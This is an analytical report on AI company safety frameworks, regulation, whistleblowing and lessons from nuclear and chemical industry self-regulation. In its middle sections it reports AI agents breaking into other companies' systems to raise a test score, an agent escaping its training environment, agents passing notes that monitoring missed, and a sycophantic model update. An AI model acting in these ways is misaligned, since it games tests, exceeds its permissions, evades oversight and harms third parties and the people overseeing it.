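Safety frameworks are now a legal matter in the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Signing is optional, and in 2025 Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

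The code includes a measure on promoting a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include leaders who explain the framework to their staff, employees who can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. It also mentions whether people use internal reporting channels and whether the company acts on their reports, which is closer to evidence of how the company behaves. A company could meet much of this measure by having a leader give a speech and sending staff a questionnaire. But if half the staff said in a survey that they were afraid to speak up, the AI Office would at least have a reason to ask questions.

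California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that this frees them from the burden of compliance.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own safety framework. For a company that barely meets the law's revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a smaller share for larger companies, so companies may care more about the embarrassment than the fine. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

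Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. A company that promises to finish every test before a release risks a fine whenever it skips one, but it can hardly break a promise to test "as appropriate". Lawyers will prefer the vaguer promise, which tells outsiders less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. That may be a coincidence, and Zarkesh attributes the change to competition, but researchers could check whether frameworks in general became vaguer once the law applied.

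The law prevents large developers from quietly abandoning their frameworks, and it guarantees employees a public document to hold their managers to. It also makes conviction harder to detect, so better evidence now comes from what a company promises beyond the legal minimum and whether it keeps those promises.

Companies also try to influence what the law will require. In October 2026, an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, thought it stronger in some ways than a rival bill. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so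 much state law.

Anthropic promised to revise the bill. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Criticism from people whose respect Anthropic values may have influenced the company. Amodei may also have been returning to an earlier view, since he had publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws in 2025.

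### What companies did in 2026

The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns delays, which set a company back more than publishing documents does. In July, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. In September, another OpenAI agent escaped from its closed training environment, and the company says it responded by pausing both the training and the testing of its strongest models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

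Both pauses followed an accident. They show that OpenAI will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, as most companies would. A framework is supposed to make a company stop earlier, when a test shows that an accident is possible.

Anthropic's delay comes closer to that. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to a specific security incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

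Anthropic's delay fits conviction better than pressure or imitation, because no law required it and the company did not wait for its rivals to do the same. Zarkesh, a former insider, doubts that Anthropic's existence has made the world better, so he has little reason to flatter it. He still calls the delay a meaningful sacrifice and credits the company with moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

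The size of the sacrifice is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reported that the investment firm Wedbush expected no material effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing needs in the near term. A company in the lead can also wait longer than one trying to catch up, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

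Anthropic can also point to a dated goal that it met. In February 2026, it set out to become at least as good at finding ways around its models' safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The goal was more specific than a promise to test "as appropriate", though Anthropic set it and judged the result itself.

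Other conduct suggests the opposite. Zarkesh says Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of a business customer's conversations, and then reversed the decision. He counts this among the safety policies abandoned because of competition. Presumably he considers it a safety policy because misuse is harder to notice without records.

The next few years may bring better evidence. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators had started work by November. Banks already have government supervisors who work alongside their staff in this way. Such evaluators could see what a framework or a survey can't show, such as whether a team finishes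 its tests just before a launch.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that one company's good example will raise the standards of the others, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". He describes several ways it could work: other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry, and responsible practices attract talented people, whom rivals also want.

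Amodei says many recruits tell Anthropic that they chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

A company that is losing engineers to a competitor over a safety practice has a reason to adopt the practice, even if it doesn't agree that the practice makes AI safer. This resembles market pressure more than moral example. The pressure is powerful because it works even on companies with no convictions, but it also limits what spreads, because a company can win applicants back by adopting only the parts of the practice that applicants can see.

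Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead the rival to overestimate how much engineers care about it. He expects the effects to be good in most cases, but a company that adopts a practice for this reason could drop it if it found that few applicants meant what they said. Amodei names no practice or company in the story, so outsiders can't check how often this has happened.

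Safety frameworks are the best evidence for his argument. Anthropic published one in 2023, two large rivals followed within eight months, 16 companies promised at Seoul to do the same, and Europe and California then wrote frameworks into their rules. Lawmakers would have found it harder to require frameworks if no company had shown it could write one and stay in business. But the example did more to raise the minimum standard than to improve the best frameworks. Two years after Anthropic's first policy, the median framework still scored 18%, and within another few months Anthropic had withdrawn one of its most demanding promises.

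Norms may spread between companies faster through employees than through documents. In July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. An engineer who takes this idea seriously can now name senior people at a rival company who do too. We don't know how many signatories changed how they work.

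### The case against leading by example

Amodei admits that his strategy has conflicting effects, because a company that leads has more influence over the others but also pushes them to go faster. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the benefits have been greater. Mowshowitz disagrees, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. If the industry's best standards are still unsafe, he argues, bringing other companies up to them is not worth speeding up the whole industry. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

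Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He believes the company has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on the same goal. This is the judgement of one former employee, and nobody can observe how fast those companies would have moved without Anthropic. Still, he identifies a weakness in the argument for leading by example, since rivals copy a leader's speed as well as its caution.

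Anthropic justifies staying in front partly by saying that others can't be trusted to lead. According to Zarkesh, this gives its employees a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors, because racing against OpenAI would be harder to defend if OpenAI turned out to be nearly as responsible. He says he recognised this bias in himself only after leaving. EconoTimes quotes his conclusion that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them.

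Acculturation is unlikely to work under these conditions, because a researcher at OpenAI probably won't want to fit in with people who treat OpenAI as a menace. But the hiring mechanism and the law don't depend on goodwill. Zarkesh's objection therefore applies most strongly to the parts of the race to the top that rely on admiration, and to any agreement that companies have to interpret in good faith.

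### Two proposals on one day

Both companies now say they want such an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*.

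OpenAI proposes that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They could raise the limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal does not specify where that threshold should be. It also does not specify who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't, so it is not yet a formal compliance regime.

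OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Models that predict the next word more accurately are usually better at understanding text. Zarkesh welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish its own scores, which AI companies normally guard closely, without any assurance that rivals would do the same. But he calls the measure a very rough guide to danger. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had been trained to refuse requests for help with weapons. He also warns that OpenAI may favour perplexity because a limit based on it would suit the company.

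The order of events that day suggests imitation, but OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed perplexity as a measure the week before. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had also called for shared global standards. That was about a week after Amodei's first essay on pacing, which came two months after the employees' letter. Each company could fairly claim that it was responding to its own staff.

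OpenAI says it wants common rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. In Granovetter's terms, its threshold for acting is above zero, and it is asking others to act with it. Anthropic has acted alone on evaluators and on a short delay, but it too leaves any larger slowdown to governments and agreement among companies. Karpf asks why the public should let the industry police itself at all, when the companies that would set the pace are competing for customers and investors.

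Anthropic will soon have to be more specific. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to produce a policy on the speed of AI development by that date, the same month it plans to begin the delayed training. If other companies adopt a waiting period before any law requires one, Amodei will have a much better example than his story about recruits. Outsiders will also be able to see whether Anthropic still waits its 14 days if a rival releases a stronger model first.

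## Why do safety norms give way inside AI companies, and can staff speak up?

Suppose a company promises to wait 14 days before using each new model. It could keep that promise the first time, then wait only 10 days the next time because a rival was ahead and nothing had gone wrong before. If nothing went wrong again, 10 days would start to look normal, and the next manager in a hurry would try to shorten the wait further. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this kind of drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a fault its engineers had known about for years.

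### How an exception becomes the rule

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from leaking through the joints. After some early flights, engineers found that gas had eroded the rings, which was a warning because the design did not allow for erosion. They studied the damage, decided that the rings still had enough margin, and made an exception so that the shuttle could fly again. It came back safely. People then began to expect some erosion, and they compared new damage with what earlier flights had survived instead of with the original design. They could then accept slightly worse damage in the same way.

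Vaughan called the process **normalisation of deviance**, the gradual acceptance of an unsafe practice because it has not yet caused a disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it ended in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. NASA was under pressure from a schedule that had already slipped several times, and had come to expect people who urged caution to prove that a launch was unsafe. The engineers could not, and their objection failed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

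The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before, but that was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose that each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

So a run of luck like that would be unsurprising, even at a level of risk that no airline passenger would accept. The calculation also assumes that every flight was equally dangerous, but the last one took off in unusual cold. AI companies face a similar problem, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, and the safe release of earlier models provides little evidence about the risks of those new abilities.

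Vaughan argued that NASA's experienced managers followed their procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe, rather than knowingly risking the astronauts' lives. If she is right, neither firing a few reckless managers nor requiring another sign-off would have prevented the disaster.

### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four conditions preceded the Challenger disaster, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and that leading AI companies now have all four. Some of what they describe is documented, but the parts that matter most to Vaughan's theory are mostly conjecture.

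| Condition | On record in AI companies | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deliver | Companies race one another to release models | People who urge caution now have to prove that a launch is unsafe |
| False assurance from past success | Companies have run models in tests without their usual safeguards | Staff accepted this because nothing had gone wrong before |
| Structural secrecy, when the division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act | Safety researchers have left, saying that products came first | Warnings failed to reach the people who decided |
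| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | Oversight was once more independent |

Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim about the burden of proof, three of them from 2014 to 2018, before any of these companies sold a chatbot. Those works explain why a race could make developers careless, but they cannot show how a company decides on a launch today.

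The second row has the best evidence. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the July test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies, also during testing. Testers can have a good reason to switch off refusals, since a model that refuses won't show them everything it can do, but they could have kept the monitoring on.

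OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the break-in, and the company's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing. We don't know whether anyone had objected to the practice and then got used to it. At NASA, engineers had seen the damage, recorded it and accepted it. A warning that nobody notices is also dangerous, but better monitoring might be enough to fix that problem, whereas people who have got used to a warning would probably get used to a clearer one.

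The word "erosion" fits AI badly because AI companies have never had a strong regulator that could become too friendly with them. The American aviation regulator had independent engineers, and its managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues themselves describe the rules for AI as embryonic.

They acknowledge these limits, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that full evidence of normalisation exists only after a disaster. They suggest a test that could be run before one. Changes to companies' safety frameworks should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive if they are drifting.

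The test would need a baseline, because competitors release models so often. Suppose rivals release important models at random times, once a month on average. About 63% of revisions would then follow a release within 30 days (1 − *e*⁻¹), even if the companies making them paid no attention to their rivals. Researchers would have to show that permissive revisions follow releases more often than that, and preferably have people judge the wording without knowing the dates.

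### Why people with doubts stay silent

The Morton Thiokol engineers objected, but in many organisations nobody does, even when most people in the room have doubts. In a meeting of ten people the day before a launch, seven might privately think the tests were too short. When the manager asks whether anyone has concerns, each of the seven may look around, see nine calm faces, conclude that the others are satisfied, and say nothing. Afterwards all ten would remember a meeting in which everyone agreed, so the next person with doubts would feel even more alone.

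Psychologists call this **pluralistic ignorance**, and it can last until somebody speaks up. The computer science students who overestimated their peers' indifference to ethics seem to have made the same mistake.

Speaking up can also put an employee's money and career at risk. Employees at frontier companies hold much of their wealth in company shares, which may lose value if a launch is late or a scandal breaks. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened in its documents that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it. Employees may fear for their reputation too, because personal references often decide who gets hired in the field. Those who believe their company is more careful than its rivals may also keep quiet out of loyalty.

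Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

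One important difference from NASA is that leaders of AI companies often talk about catastrophe in public, and their staff discuss it casually. An employee can say that AI might end humanity without surprising anyone. It is probably harder to tell a particular team that its model is not ready to release on schedule, because that objection has unwelcome consequences for the people in the room.

Nobody seems to have published a sound survey of how often staff at frontier companies keep safety concerns to themselves. The large surveys of AI researchers mostly covered people at universities and did not include this question. A good survey would sample at random from staff lists, with anonymity promised through an outside body. Respondents would say whether they would have delayed the last launch and what share of their colleagues they think would have. A large gap between the share who would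 have delayed it and the guesses would be good evidence of pluralistic ignorance. If the guesses were accurate, silence would more likely come from fear or from real agreement.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

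OpenAI says its own investigation found a pattern of misconduct and violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a public statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said what information was involved, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

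The three give different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak says the head of safety told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored, and according to the joint letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

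The fired OpenAI safety researchers published their letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They deny telling a news site about problems with monitoring the company's Astra model, and they fear that OpenAI will use their case to limit what outside auditors may see. They also write that OpenAI carried out and announced the dismissals so abruptly that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

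Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a policy on confidential information while doing safety work, and a company can punish a real violation in a way that frightens everyone else. The dismissals came a month after METR's report and the news article about Astra, which fits both retaliation and an honest search for a leak.

OpenAI's staff don't know exactly what their three colleagues did wrong. The company may be keeping quiet to protect those colleagues' privacy or its own position in a lawsuit, but employees who have to talk to outside evaluators can't tell which conversations are safe, so the prudent choice is to say less. A Chinese account, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), quotes a similar complaint from Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July. Achiam doesn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but says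 it matters a great deal what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

An outsider with access to the records could check whether OpenAI has dismissed people outside the safety team for similar violations. If OpenAI usually just warns them, the researchers' account becomes more likely.

### Two resignations

Two days after the news of the dismissals, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had left OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had therefore seen the company's formal safety process up close, and he did not think the problem was a missing rule.

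Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought they could not take enough care while rushing from launch to launch. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and airports, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

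OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that the company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Some readers were suspicious of Robinson's motives. One proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold.

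Robinson's criticism differs from Vaughan's theory because NASA's managers did not realise how far they had moved from their own standards, whereas OpenAI openly describes trial and error as its method. Robinson argues that agents can now do damage that nobody can quickly correct. Trial and error may be a good method for a chatbot that gives bad recipes, because the company can correct the fault the next day.

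Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His posts had an audience of 100 million, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He accused the companies of recklessly rushing to build superintelligent models that improve themselves, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The Straits Times attributes much the same admission to Anthropic itself.

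Hubinger's reply is evidence against a general culture of silence at Anthropic, since a senior employee publicly agreed with one of the company's harshest critics. But the two were discussing the whole industry's direction, so their exchange doesn't show how Anthropic treats a junior engineer who wants to stop a specific release.

### What a resignation can tell us

Public resignations cannot tell us how common a complaint is, because people who are content rarely write essays about it and people who are afraid may leave quietly. Similar complaints from several people are more convincing, and Barkett and colleagues suggest studying them together. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, said publicly in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety staff and wrote of constant "pressures to set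 aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). But these accounts are not independent, because later leavers have read the earlier letters and may describe their own frustrations in the same terms.

A resignation is most useful when it leads to something others can check. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the safety team that Leike helped to lead. Tech Brew reports that the *New Yorker* later found the team had received only 1–2%, at most a tenth of the promised amount. That figure supports Leike's complaint far better than the same complaint from a second colleague would. Others could test Robinson's claim that OpenAI lacks time for care in a similar way, by comparing how many days the safety team asked for before each of the 12 launches with how many it got.

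### Has an objection ever stopped a release?

OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week that Robinson resigned, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had not met the required standard, according to KLVI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). This counts against the idea that people at OpenAI must now prove a launch unsafe, since the model had to pass the tests before release. But the decision came days after a second escape by one of OpenAI's agents, when the whole industry was watching. A formal review also stopped this release, and nobody has reported that an individual employee's objection was decisive.

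In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements looked good and users in a trial liked the update. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and said it would let testers' impressions block a release in future.

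The public record seems to contain no clear case in which one employee's objection delayed a frontier model, but such delays may happen without becoming public. When a manager agrees to another week of testing, the employee who asked for it has no reason to resign or call a journalist, and the company may not want to announce that its model had a problem. Failed objections are more likely to become news, so a company that listens to most objections could look from outside as if it ignores them all.

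### What could protect people who speak up

A reporting channel is the simplest remedy. Anthropic promised in its 2024 framework to let staff report breaches of it anonymously, and not to use contracts that would discourage former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But anonymity is hard to protect in small teams. If only six people have seen a test result, a manager who reads a complaint about it knows that one of them probably wrote it. Companies have also published little about how many reports they receive or what they do about them.

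A ban on retaliation has a different weakness. A company can say it dismissed employees for something other than raising concerns, as OpenAI did. Barkett and colleagues would require companies to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for the launch. Such records might not prevent retaliation, but they would let an investigator see what an employee had objected to and whether the objection came before the company found fault with that employee.

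Outside reviewers could hear from people who don't dare to complain to a manager. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its own framework. They cite research in which employees worked more carefully when they expected an audit and told auditors about problems they had kept from senior managers. Other employees may hold back if they suspect the reviewer will repeat what they say. In the mildest version of the proposal, an accounting firm mainly reads policies and organisation charts, and the company can act without waiting for the result. In the most demanding version, reviewers also examine technical systems every year, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

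Reviewers who interview staff could also correct pluralistic ignorance without revealing what any individual said. If they reported that 28 of 40 people interviewed thought the last round of tests was too short, those 28 would learn that they were in the majority. The paper does not suggest this, but it would take little extra work once the interviews were under way.

Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to third-party compliance reviews by 2025. Companies have reason to worry about the security risks of these reviews. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A compliance review also takes the company's framework as given, so a company with a vague framework could pass even if most of its safety staff thought the tests were inadequate.

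Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on serious risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage, so a worry about hurried tests may not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so it would not clearly protect someone who told an outside evaluator such as METR more than the company allowed.

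From 2027, California's attorney general has to publish anonymized yearly figures on the reports employees make under the law. A low number could mean that staff have few serious concerns or that they don't trust the channel, and only a confidential survey could show which.

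## Have compliance regimes changed safety culture in other industries?

Other industries have had compliance regimes for decades, so researchers have been able to study their effects. American nuclear plants became much safer while an institute founded by their owners inspected them. A voluntary programme in the chemical industry did not make its members cut pollution faster, though it may have prevented accidents. A surgical checklist had impressive results in eight hospitals, but hardly any effect across Ontario after the province made hospitals publish how often they used it. Scholars disagree about whether privacy law created a strong profession within companies or only more paperwork. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often such regimes succeed, but the differences between them suggest what success depends on.

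### Nuclear power: grades behind closed doors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, on top of stricter government rules. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a white paper for a federal commission, summarises his findings. Rees wrote that before the Three Mile Island accident, managers had a "fossil fuel mentality" and didn't appreciate how much more oversight a reactor needs than a coal-fired plant.

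After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for just that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site and two weeks at the site, where they also watched staff handle simulator exercises. INPO avoided writing its reports as checklists because it didn't want plants to tick boxes.

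INPO then graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president took the chief executives of all 26 companies into a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the problems to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the sites with a 1. An executive quoted in Claims Journal (2010) said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

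INPO earned that standing partly at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough to satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to shut the plant down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a restart plan, a panel INPO had convened condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

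Rees thought INPO worked because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all nuclear power, so each company had reason to care how the worst one ran its plants. INPO could also go to the chief executive when a plant manager resisted, and it raised its standards as plants improved.

Harder penalties backed up the embarrassment. INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. The industry's mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. It also required companies to belong to INPO or show equally good oversight, and none had ever left.

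The results in nuclear power look good. Stoneturn Consultants report that after Three Mile Island, the average radiation dose among plant workers who received any fell by more than 90%. Plants also had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. These figures are better evidence of safety culture than a written policy because they depend on how people run the plants.

But every American nuclear company joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and companies hired many managers from the Navy, which had its own strict nuclear safety tradition. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, mostly credits a federal law that makes nuclear companies share the costs of a large accident at any plant. On this account, the companies policed one another to protect their money.

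The system also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented this by following their own procedures. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily judge, because INPO keeps its grades secret. In 1985, a report the industry had commissioned recommended naming the best and worst plants, which was the only recommendation the industry rejected.

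### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

Chemical companies had a similar reason to act together. After the Bhopal disaster, polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

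Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for a factory of its size in the same branch of the industry.

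Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier to begin with than similar companies that did not. They also improved more slowly. For the average company outside the programme, the yearly rate at which emissions fell was 10.8 percentage points higher after 1990 than before. For members, the increase was 9.1 points smaller, which leaves only

10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 points.

King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined to hide among more respectable ones. Membership gave them some protection, because after an accident they could say they had followed accepted practice.

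They did not claim that the programme made members worse. When they compared companies with themselves over time, members' slower progress relative to similar companies was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The programme may have helped non-members improve by drawing attention to them, in which case comparing the two groups would understate its benefit.

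*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, the study used pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join. It assumed that this pressure did not otherwise affect accidents. That assumption may not hold, because a manager under pressure over pollution may also repair pipes and retrain staff.

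Matching members with similar non-members instead lowered the estimated reduction to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The first estimate implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme (2.99 ÷ 0.693), so the second would be a reduction of roughly 15%. Both estimates suggest the programme reduced accidents, but they differ too much for anyone to rely on the higher one.

An accident can shut down a company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore needed help preventing accidents more than they needed a threat, which may be why a programme without penalties did better on accidents than on pollution.

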